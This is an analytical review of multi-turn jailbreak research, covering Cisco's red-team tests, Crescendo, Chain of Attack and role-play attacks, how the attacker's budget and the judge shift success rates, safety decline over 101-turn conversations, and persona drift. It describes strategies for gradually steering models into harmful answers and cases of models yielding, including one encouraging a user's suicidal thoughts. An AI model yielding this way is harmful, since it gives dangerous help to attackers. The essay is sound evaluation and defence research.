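The difference between the two sets of attacks can't fully explain the results, though, because the other twelve models faced the same sets and did worse in the longer tests. Amazon's models must have been unusually weak against the single prompts, unusually strong against the longer attacks, or both. For Nova Micro and Nova Lite, the weakness against single prompts seems more important. Their multi-turn rates of about 30% were higher than those of any OpenAI or Anthropic model, while their single-prompt rates were nearly double the next highest. Nova 2 Lite, however,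 had the lowest multi-turn rate of all fifteen models.

Another possibility is that some smaller models fail to complete a harmful task even when they attempt it. About 12% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded against the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, half the rate for the full model. A judge who asks whether the attacker got what he wanted would count both a muddled answer and a refusal as failed attacks. Reading the failed attacks would show whether the small models refused or answered badly, and would be worth doing before concluding that they have better judgment.

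### Comparing the same goals in both forms

A fairer test of conversation length would make the same requests in one message and over several. In 2024, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* did this with models that are now obsolete. The average success rate was 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for multi-turn prompts, a much smaller difference than Cisco found for most models.

That average combined models with differences in opposite directions. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt, and none worked only over several turns. So a model can resist a request better when the attacker spreads it over several turns, and Nova's results may be partly genuine.

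*MultiBreak* (2026), a newer benchmark, also compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks that had the same harmful aims. It used an automated tool to write the single prompts and found that the multi-turn attacks exposed more failures. Even this doesn't settle how much length matters, because a tool that was bad at writing single prompts would make conversations look more dangerous than they are.

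The same problem affects one of Cisco's recommendations. Conley and Chang suggest a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would cover eight of the fifteen. But Cisco could shrink the gap for GPT-5.4 without changing the model, by replacing some of the single prompts with ones that work better on it. A high multi-turn rate, or a rise in that rate since the previous version on the same test, would be a better reason to review a model.

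### What reasoning did to Grok

In Conley and Chang's results, turning on Grok's reasoning mode lowered the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-prompt rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. Infosecurity Magazine incorrectly reported that Grok became much more vulnerable with reasoning on. SC Media and Cybersecurity Dive reported the direction correctly.

This comparison is one of the more useful in the report because the model and the attacks stayed the same. With reasoning, multi-turn attacks on Grok succeeded about half as often, but single prompts succeeded only about 30% less often. Reasoning may have helped Grok detect where a conversation was heading before it replied. Conley and Chang did not test that explanation, and they call the change an association.

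One pair of results from one company also doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general. The o1 models and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasoned their way to an innocent interpretation of a request and then answered it, and Grok with reasoning still had the third-highest multi-turn rate of the fifteen. The results do show that "Grok 4.1 Fast" is not a precise enough name for a safety test. Developers choose the configuration for their applications, and users may not know which one they are talking to.

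### Role play did best, Crescendo worst

The five strategies were role play, misdirection through ambiguous context, rewording a request after a refusal, splitting up information and reassembling it, and Crescendo. Across all the models, role play succeeded most often, at 29.89%, and Crescendo least often, at 20.04%. With roughly 1,400 attacks per strategy, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly ten percentage points.

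*SafeDialBench* had found the opposite, with Crescendo beating role play on nearly every model. Its role-play conversations were scripted in advance, whereas Cisco's attackers could adapt to each reply. That change may have helped role play more than Crescendo, which was adaptive in both tests. Developers had also had two years to train their models against Crescendo since Microsoft published it. Either explanation could be right, but the two studies don't provide enough evidence to tell which.

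Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. For each strategy, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok without reasoning did badly against all five strategies, so defending it against role play alone would not have helped much.

Cisco's results for particular subjects are less reliable because most categories had only 75 attacks across all fifteen models, or five per model. The overall success rate was 61% for the murder category, 48% for branded content, 41% for prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) and 4% for bomb threats, or two successes in 54 attacks. Companies have good reason to worry about leaked instructions, but a leak is a different kind of failure from help with a murder, and the headline rates count both equally. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% could therefore represent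 mostly minor failures or mostly serious ones.

### The open models and the biology test

Cisco had tested eight open models in November 2025, and *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in all of them. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, the lowest multi-turn attack success rate was again for a very small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, at 25.86%, and the highest was for Mistral Large-2, at 92.78%. The other six models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

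Multi-turn attacks on the open models succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The same pattern holds for some of the closed models, though Cisco wrote in its summary of the May report that it "holds in closed ones" without that qualification. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 was nine times as high in the multi-turn tests, but Nova 2 Lite's was less than a quarter of its single-prompt rate. Multiples also exaggerate changes in small numbers. The rate for Grok without reasoning rose by 54 percentage points, compared with 22 for GPT-5.4, but was only 2.6 times its single-prompt rate.

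Cisco also claims that the gap between the two rates tended to be wider for companies whose public statements emphasise capability and narrower for those that emphasise safety. I think this is one of the study's weakest findings, though Cybersecurity Dive called it one of the most significant. Conley and Chang give no measure of what a company emphasises, the May test included only five companies, and the gap depends on which prompts Cisco chose. Amazon's large gap in the other direction also doesn't obviously fit the claim.

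In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on another Cisco test, about biological weapons. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Digital Trends doesn't give a success rate, the number of attempts or the model versions, or say who judged the answers, so its account doesn't show how common such failures are.

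The headline of Constantin's article on the test includes the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%". This is almost certainly the May report's overall figure for Grok without reasoning. Grok was not among the three chatbots named in the biology test, and the 88% covers every kind of request, including those about branded content.

### How the developers' own tests compare

Cisco mainly criticizes public benchmarks. Conley and Chang name three widely used ones that test one message at a time, HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, and argue that companies rely too much on such scores when choosing a model. Developers' internal tests can include longer conversations. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's internal testing had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

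OpenAI's tests of safety summaries aren't directly comparable with Cisco's tests, because OpenAI simulated users at risk instead of attackers and reported only an improvement, not a success rate. A developer that tests its finished chatbot with filters switched on should normally get a lower failure rate than Cisco did for the same model, and both results could be accurate.

Conley and Chang call Anthropic's Risk Reports a step in the right direction, but say the reports focus on whether a model has reached a catastrophic level of capability, not on how often each strategy succeeds against it. To make such success rates comparable, developers would have to publish the number of turns allowed, the judge's instructions and whether filters were active, and Cisco's own report does not include all of this.

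The research organisation FAR.AI tested newer models in July 2026, and its results give some support to Cisco's ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each provided such help for less than $300. Anthropic and OpenAI's models did better than xAI's and Google's in both studies, so Cisco's choice of prompts probably doesn't fully explain the difference. FAR.AI did not measure the effect of adding messages to a conversation.

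### What Cisco sells

Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests companies' AI systems and adds protective filters to them. In its summary of the May report, Cisco argues that if no model is safe against persistent attackers, protection has to move outside the model, and says the research is meant to inform products like AI Defense. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research in this area, was more cautious in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Cisco tested the models without added guardrails, so the report offers no evidence about how well the company's own guardrails would work.

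OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI did not immediately respond to Cybersecurity Dive's request for comment.

Cisco has since begun working with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it tested. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced on 9 November that AI Defense would use an Anthropic model to plan and write attacks on customers' systems, within limits the customer sets. The announcement came more than five months after the May report and is no reason to doubt Claude's scores in it. But the partnership gives Cisco a stake in Anthropic's reputation, which readers of Cisco's future rankings should know about. If Cisco also uses the new attacker in those rankings, the success rate of attacks on a model could rise even though the model has not changed.

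## How far measured success depends on the attacker's budget and the judge

A stronger attacker, a larger search budget or a more lenient judge can raise a model's attack success rate. In 2024 the company Scale AI used experienced people with a chat window as attackers, which safety tests rarely did at the time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked them to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B under four defences.

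The 240 goals came from the HarmBench benchmark. Up to three people worked on each goal separately, for at most 30 minutes each and with no limit on messages. An answer counted only if the person who obtained it, another human reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-message attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks together |
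|---|---|---|
| RR (a form of circuit breakers) | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' own tests) |

Li and colleagues write in their summary that human testers had success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single-digit rates. This is true of CYGNET and roughly true of LAT. But the testers' success rate against RR was about 52%, and automated attacks beat DERTA on two thirds of the goals.

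The study showed that a low success rate for automated single-message attacks is poor evidence of safety against a determined person. CYGNET did better than RR against the automated attacks but worse against people, so the automated tests ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

It did not establish that the extra messages made the difference. The testers could also take up to an hour and a half per goal between them, choose among three randomness settings and use their own ingenuity. About 92% of their successes took more than one message, but nobody asked them to try with only one. Li and colleagues themselves warn against a one-to-one comparison with the automated attacks. (The judging probably did not favour the testers, since GPT-4o threw out between 6% and 12% of the answers that human reviewers had accepted.)

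*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that these could work as well as the originals or better. A conversation may therefore help an attacker partly by showing what works, after which one message can be enough.

Automated multi-turn attacks were scarce in 2024, but researchers now have enough of them to compare, and the models are newer. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, with 2,912 user messages, and *MultiBreak* later replayed the multi-turn ones to GPT-5, once each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 8.7% of them successful, while GPT-4o-mini judged 42.2% successful, a difference that comes from the judge. Neither figure shows how well a person would do against GPT-5, because a replayed script can't adapt to the model's replies.

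### One attack on GPT-5, counted four ways

Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of budget and judge by running five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench goals. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the messages for all five attacks, and no conversation went beyond five turns.

With the large budget, each attack followed its original design and could use up to 50 interactions per goal. A message and its reply count as one interaction, even if the attacker later withdraws the message. With the small budget, an attack could use at most ten interactions, could retry a message no more than three times and could not restart after failing.

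The researchers also counted successes in two ways. One count used whichever judge belonged to the attack, and the other required three judges to agree. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
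| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack, which backtracks when a conversation is not getting closer to its goal, looks like the most dangerous attack in the first column, with success on 129 of the 159 goals (81.1%). Zhang and colleagues got this figure from a new run, not from the paper that introduced the attack. The small budget alone reduces the total to 73 goals, the three judges alone reduce it to 33, and both together reduce it to 18. Crescendo, the gradual approach described earlier, ranks last in the first column but second when the small budget and three judges are combined.

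For Chain of Attack, the two controls work almost independently. With the small budget, 57% of the successes remain, and with the three judges, 26% remain. If the two effects were fully independent, the success rate under both controls would be 11.8%, close to the measured 11.3%. The three judges confirmed about a quarter of the claimed successes at either budget, so the additional search produced real and doubtful successes in much the same proportion.

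The budget and judge also affect how models compare. Under its own budget and judge, Chain of Attack succeeded on 92.5% of the goals against GPT-4o and 81.1% against GPT-5, which suggests that the newer model is only slightly safer. With both the budget and the judge controlled, the rates are 44.7% and 11.3%. When nearly every attempt counts as a success, the rates for two models can't differ much, even if one is safer.

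### Why more search finds more

An attacker with 50 interactions can abandon a failing conversation and try something else. X-Teaming could use ten strategies for each goal with the large budget but only one with the small budget, and ActorBreaker went from five plans to one. If the fourth plan is the first to succeed, the large-budget test records a success and the small-budget test a failure, although the model would have given the same replies.

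The gain was smaller than independent attempts would produce. If ten interactions succeed on 11.3% of the goals, five independent rounds of ten would succeed on about 45%. Chain of Attack reached only 20.8%, partly because some goals are much harder than others. The attack also stops once its own judge rates an attempt as successful, so it may leave much of its budget unused.

In the table, Crescendo's success rate seems to depend little on the budget, largely because the attack gets one conversation per goal. A larger budget mostly allows more retries of refused messages, which apparently added little. Repeating the whole conversation helped far more in Microsoft's 2024 tests, where at least one of ten runs per goal nearly always succeeded.

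Measured success also depends on the choice of attack. In a further test with up to 20 interactions, no restarts and one of the three judges, X-Teaming succeeded on only 3.1% of the goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Crescendo succeeded on 30.8%. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming did better, with 32.7% to Crescendo's 25.2%. A company that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with X-Teaming might conclude that the model was nearly immune to multi-turn attacks.

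Successes at high budget are still real. Under the three judges, Chain of Attack obtained 33 harmful answers with the large budget and 18 with the small one, and the additional 15 are as harmful as the rest. The difference is somewhat reassuring for providers, because limiting retries and restarts might prevent such failures. Li and colleagues suggest that future defences explore these limits. But an attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, and ordinary users would find a limit of ten messages intolerable.

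### What a lenient judge lets through

All three judges in these tests were GPT-4o with different instructions. The instructions for Chain of Attack's judge include, as an example of success, a reply that declines the request but then offers something on the subject anyway. The instructions for Foot-in-the-Door's judge require specific details that answer the request.

Suppose a library's chatbot says it can't name a borrower but adds that the book is on loan to a teacher. The first of these judges might well count that as a success, but the second probably would not, because the reply contains no name. Multi-turn attacks produce many partial answers like this one, so their measured success depends heavily on which partial answers the judge counts.

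Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed alongside an attack can inflate its results. On the replies that Foot-in-the-Door obtained, Chain of Attack's judge counted fewer than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did.

Requiring three judges to agree can miss real successes. If each judge recognised 90% of the real successes and their mistakes were independent, all three would agree on only 73% of them. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same model does all the judging and any blind spot it has would affect all three judgements. The stricter count may also understate the success of Chain of Attack in particular, because that attack stopped when its own judge counted a success. With a more demanding judge, it might have continued and obtained a fuller answer. The 11.3% is therefore a more cautious estimate than 81.1%, but it isn't the true rate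 either.

### Eight judges, the same replies

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers to see how researchers decide what counts as harm. Five papers developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

They then gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies, which an automated single-message attack had drawn from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 520 AdvBench goals. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand and found nearly equal success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 higher, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool put Llama 3 higher, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2.

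Both disagreements have identifiable causes. The moderation tool read each reply without the request and flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 answers from Llama 3 that the researcher had labelled harmful, and 14 of those were fake news, fake reviews and similar misinformation. (Its difference between the models was also small enough to be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.)

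Even with a single judge, the measured success rate can depend on which scores count as a success. When GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of which they rejected. The 112 disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes. A judge can therefore agree with people about most replies and still be unreliable on the few that determine the attack success rate.

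A different choice of judge is less likely to reverse a large difference between attacks. When Wan and colleagues disabled refusals by altering the models internally, all eight judges rated this more effective than the single-message attack, by between 58 and 91 percentage points. Their study used two old models, and one person did all the hand labelling, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The finding that the choice of judge can reverse a close comparison does not depend on those rates.

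A stricter judge can be less accurate. In *MultiBreak*, with one try per attack, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of attacks on a small DeepSeek model as successful, while GPT-4o-mini counted 26.6%. When people checked a sample of the replies, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini only 13% of the time. Llama Guard still flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini did better, agreeing with people 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Llama Guard. Researchers who compare several models therefore need to check their judge by hand on replies from each model.

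Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Giving every attack the same budget helps make the quantities comparable, but using the same judge does not guarantee accurate measurement, because the judge may be equally wrong about all the attacks.

### What is left after the controls

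Chain of Attack still succeeded on 18 goals, and as far as the test can show, the chatbot really did fail on these. The attacker had at most ten interactions, and three sets of instructions produced the same verdict. The failure of 141 other requests would not deter someone who wants one harmful answer. Li and colleagues point out that malicious users generally want information about a few subjects and can spend more time on them than the testers did.

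A sample of 159 goals is still fairly small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier statistical work that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. With 159 goals, Chain of Attack's measured 11.3% on GPT-5 is consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 17%, and Crescendo's 18.3% with one between about 13% and 25%. Crescendo's lead could therefore be due to chance, but Chain of Attack's fall from 81.1% is too large for chance to explain.

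### The same goals in one message and in several

*MultiBreak* contains 10,389 scripted conversations, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Its researchers compared these with machine-written single prompts for the same goals, trying each prompt and conversation once. The conversations' advantage grew with the number of messages. In the five categories where single prompts had done worst, the researchers reported increases of up to 44.8% for six-message conversations.

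This equalises the number of tries during the test, but not the search that came before it. The researchers had already run candidate conversations against four open models. They accepted a conversation if at least 75% of model-judge pairs counted it as a success, and rewrote promising ones that fell short. They describe no such selection for the single prompts. Each accepted conversation had therefore been through many attempts before its single try in the test, and the test included close relatives of the models used for selection.

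One try also gets six replies in a six-message conversation but only one with a single prompt. Categories chosen because single prompts did badly in them would probably show some improvement on almost any second test, because very low scores are partly due to bad luck.

A smaller experiment in *MultiBreak* avoids some of these problems. The researchers had their tools write conversations for 50 new goals without further training. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the original single prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for conversations of two to six messages and 14.8% for conversations of seven to ten. Against the DeepSeek model, the rates were 14.0%, 16.8% and 17.8%. The conversations still did better, but by a much smaller margin, and on Llama the longer ones did worse than the shorter ones. With 50 goals, 8.0% is only four successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about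 3% to 19%. The single prompts were also ordinary ones from an existing collection, so part of the advantage may come from the tool that wrote the conversations.

A fairer comparison would give the single-turn attacker as many replies from the model as the multi-turn attacker gets. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this by giving each multi-turn attack one attempt of at most five turns and adjusting the single-turn attacks to send roughly as many messages. One single-turn attack can revise its prompt up to five times, and the target model sees each version without the earlier ones. Both attackers then have a similar number of chances to learn from the model's replies, and the main remaining difference is whether the model can read the earlier messages.

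## Safety over a hundred messages: an experiment and its possible explanations

Most of the attacks described so far last no more than ten turns and stop once they succeed. In a study from September 2026, Salmani and Lewis had a simulated user press the same harmful request until the model had replied 51 times. They recorded whether each reply was safe, including those after the first unsafe one.

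The experiment used three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The two harmful goals were to get specialised medical advice, such as doses that a doctor should decide, and to get information about building a weapon. A second copy of the model under test played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the goal. It relied on persistence and used none of the usual jailbreak tricks, such as coded text or an assigned persona. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

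Because the same model was on both sides, neither side was more capable. But each model also faced a different opponent, so the results do not show which of the three is safest.

### From six replies to 51

Salmani and Lewis number messages by depth, starting with the user's opening request at depth 0. The first reply is at depth 1 and the user's next message is at depth 2, so a conversation that ends at depth 11 has six replies and one that ends at depth 101 has 51.

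For the short conversations, the researchers built ten complete trees for each model and goal. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until depth 11, so each tree contains 2^11, or 2,048, conversations. The researchers calculated the safe-response rate over every reply at a given depth.

Twenty more levels would have produced over two billion conversations per tree, so for the long conversations the researchers had each side write only one message at a time until depth 101. They did this 2,500 times for each model and goal.

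| Model | Goal | First reply | Depth 11 (reply 6) | Depth 101 (reply 51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates for single replies, so the fall is not just the result of having more chances to fail.

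In all six rows, between two thirds and three quarters of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply. A test with six replies would therefore have revealed most of the problem, which a test with one message would have missed.

The starting rates are uncertain because they come from only 20 replies, two from each of the ten trees. A rate of 85% means 17 of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. (The long test has exactly the same starting rates, so it may have reused these replies.) At depth 11 the ten trees contain 20,480 replies, but these share much of their history, so they carry far less information than that many separate conversations would. Still, the rate fell by at least 39 percentage points in every row, which is hard to attribute to chance.

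The rate of safe replies can fall over a conversation even if a model is no more likely to give in after 30 refusals than at the start. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of giving in at each reply until it first does so, and never refuses again after that. Only 21% of conversations would still be safe at reply 51.

The measured rates don't fit that simple pattern either. If GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies on the medical goal had kept falling as fast as it did over the first six replies, almost none would have been safe by reply 51, yet 28% were. Either the model was much more resistant in some conversations than in others, or it often went back to refusing. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future tests consider the time to the first unsafe reply and how well a model recovers after partly complying. Those measurements would show which explanation is correct.

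### Worse replies to milder messages

Llama Guard also labelled the simulated user's messages. Early in the conversation, it rated many of them unsafe but most of the model's replies safe. From about depth 30 or 40, roughly half or more of the user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation. The model's replies were now safe less often than the user's messages, and the share of safe replies fell again near the end.

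If each reply depended only on the message before it, milder messages should have led to safer replies. Salmani and Lewis therefore suspect that the conversation history was responsible. The earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies were all still in the model's context.

They also warn that a message Llama Guard classifies as safe may still pursue the harmful goal, for example by referring back to an earlier reply. The user's messages may even have become milder because the model had started to comply, since a user who is already getting answers has less need to spell out the request. The simulated user, itself a chatbot with safety training, may also have gradually stopped playing its hostile role.

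The judge could also be wrong about the replies. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that an increasingly hostile conversation may influence a classifier that reads all of it, so the same cautious answer might count as safe at depth 5 and unsafe at depth 95. They mention comparing judgments of the full conversation with judgments of single turns, but give no results. No one checked the labels by hand, and *MultiBreak*'s human check had shown how often Llama Guard can flag harmless replies.

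The medical goal makes this problem worse, because ordinary health information can look much like advice that only a doctor should give. The weapon results are probably easier to interpret, and they show a similar fall from a higher starting point.

Three fairly small models and two requests can show that safety sometimes declines under sustained pressure, but not how common this is, and Salmani and Lewis claim no more than that. The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with long conversations in which nobody applied pressure. Researchers could have given the same models 50 harmless exchanges and then made the harmful request once. A low safe-response rate after that would point to length itself, and a high one would point to the pressure or to the model's own concessions. (OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long chats, but that observation doesn't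 separate these causes either.)

### Does one concession lead to another?

Salmani and Lewis suggest that one partial concession may make the next more likely. The best evidence on this from real conversations comes from Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University. Their paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from a Stanford collection. The replies came from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm, and the Stanford project had labelled which messages were undesirable.

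The share of earlier content labelled undesirable predicted whether the next reply would be too, with an odds ratio of 4.7. If a reply would otherwise have a 10% chance of being undesirable, a one-unit increase in the measure raises that to about 34%. An undesirable user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, which is compatible with no effect.

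This result fits quite well with the 101-depth experiment. Johnson and Huo measured the effect of length after allowing for what the conversation contained. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, every additional message from the user added pressure, and another concession often followed, so length could matter a great deal there simply because of what the extra exchanges contained.

Johnson and Huo also argue that the order of the three odds ratios rules out rival explanations, including fatigue in long conversations and the tendency of conversations to stay on one topic. That claim is too strong, because an odds ratio depends on the unit of measurement, so a ratio for a share of the conversation isn't directly comparable with one for a single message. People also differ, and someone whose chats have been full of delusional ideas will probably raise them again. The model may then agree for the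 same reason as before, rather than because it agreed earlier.

To deal with part of this problem, they also shuffled the labels within each conversation. The correlation between one reply and the next was −0.07 after shuffling, compared with 0.09 in the original order. Undesirable replies therefore clustered, and differences between users can't explain that. The correlation is weak, though, and a change of subject halfway through a conversation could also produce it.

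Refusals may carry over in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that an explicit refusal in the history can make a model more guarded afterwards. They also report that as a successful attack proceeds, the model's internal state moves away from the features associated with refusal.

### What the model's internal state adds

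Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for why a model might keep complying. When they replaced each of their five Crescendo conversations with a direct request for the same thing, their classifier consistently labelled much more of the final reply as harmful.

They suggest that no single message in a Crescendo attack contains enough harmful context to move the model out of the internal state it is in when it answers harmless questions. By the last turn, the model has everything it needs to write the harmful answer, but its internal state still resembles that of an ordinary conversation.

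This would also explain why circuit breakers had uneven results against Crescendo. They lowered the attack's success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% when the goal was instructions for an incendiary device, but hardly changed it when the goal was a drug recipe (23.5% and 23.1%). Circuit breakers can only work when the model's internal state looks harmful, and on some subjects the conversation may have kept it from looking that way. Each goal was attacked at most 20 times, so some of this variation is chance.

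The explanation is harder to apply to the 101-depth experiment. A Crescendo user hides the goal until the end, but Salmani and Lewis's simulated user stated it in the opening message, and the models nearly always recognised it then. For the explanation to hold, something would have to move the model's state away from the one that led it to refuse, even though the original request was still in the history. The user's milder wording or the model's own partial answers might do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only Crescendo, so their results can't show which.

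### Insistent users and distant text

A model might also give in because the user keeps insisting. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user's views sycophancy. Salmani and Lewis cite earlier work on it, but they did not test it.

Sycophancy is difficult to distinguish from consistency with earlier concessions, because an insistent user usually obtains some concessions. One could separate them by replacing every concession in the history with a refusal while leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the model still gave in more often as the conversation went on, the user's insistence would be enough to explain it. The odds ratio of 2.7 for an undesirable user message fits sycophancy, but it would also fit a model that just answers whatever it is asked.

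The other mechanism Salmani and Lewis mention is that models use long texts unevenly. An early refusal or an instruction at the start might lose influence as more messages follow.

The timing counts against neglect of distant text as the main cause. Most of the decline happened within six replies, when there was little distant text to neglect. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise found that the first added exchange usually had the largest effect on the model's internal state. Poor use of distant text could still contribute to the slower decline between depths 11 and 101. But the opening request was as far back as the first refusal, so a model that neglected both would have lost some evidence of harm as well as its own objection. The simulated user kept bringing up the goal while the refusals may have become rarer, and that imbalance concerns the content of the messages more than their position.

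### Drifting out of the assistant's role

Language models can imitate many kinds of speaker, and companies train them to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can slip out of that role during a conversation and become less safe as a result. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers gave three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) 275 roles to play, such as reviewer, bard and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions in each role, and the researchers averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a similar scale, with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, close to the model's ordinary assistant persona.

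The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual state.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each target model had 100 conversations per subject with each simulated user, covering four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual persona throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Since the coding conversations could be just as long, the number of turns can't have been the main cause of this drift.

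"Drift" may also be a slightly misleading word. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. If so, a practical question might bring a model back to its usual persona quite quickly, although what the user writes next also depends on the conversation so far.

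To test whether a model's position on the axis affects safety, the researchers assigned it a role, asked one unrelated question and then made a harmful request. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful requests. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave a harmful answer. Harmful answers became more common further from that end, with a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because the choice of role also matters. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

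The researchers also tried to hold the model in place with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and v has a length of 1. At a position of 8, h·v − τ is 3, and the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. At a position of 3, h·v − τ is −2, and the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the method adds 2v, which moves the model back up to 5.

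Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,100 prompts that combined an assigned persona with a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the personas and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without them. Capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. Given the rates with personas, roughly 26% to 35% of the answers would still be harmful. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

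These prompts assigned the persona at the start, so the 60% doesn't measure how well capping would work against gradual pressure. The evidence for longer conversations comes from case studies. In one, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

Persona drift does not obviously explain the 101-depth experiment. Practical how-to questions were among the messages that kept models closest to the assistant persona, and a request for a dose or a weapon design is a how-to question. A model can give dangerous instructions in the same polite, orderly style it uses for a recipe. Drift seems more likely to matter when a user confides in a chatbot, plays out a story with it or presses it about its inner life. Some of the medical conversations may have included such exchanges. The experiment's models are open, so researchers could calculate an Assistant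 Axis for each and track the model's position on it through all 51 replies.

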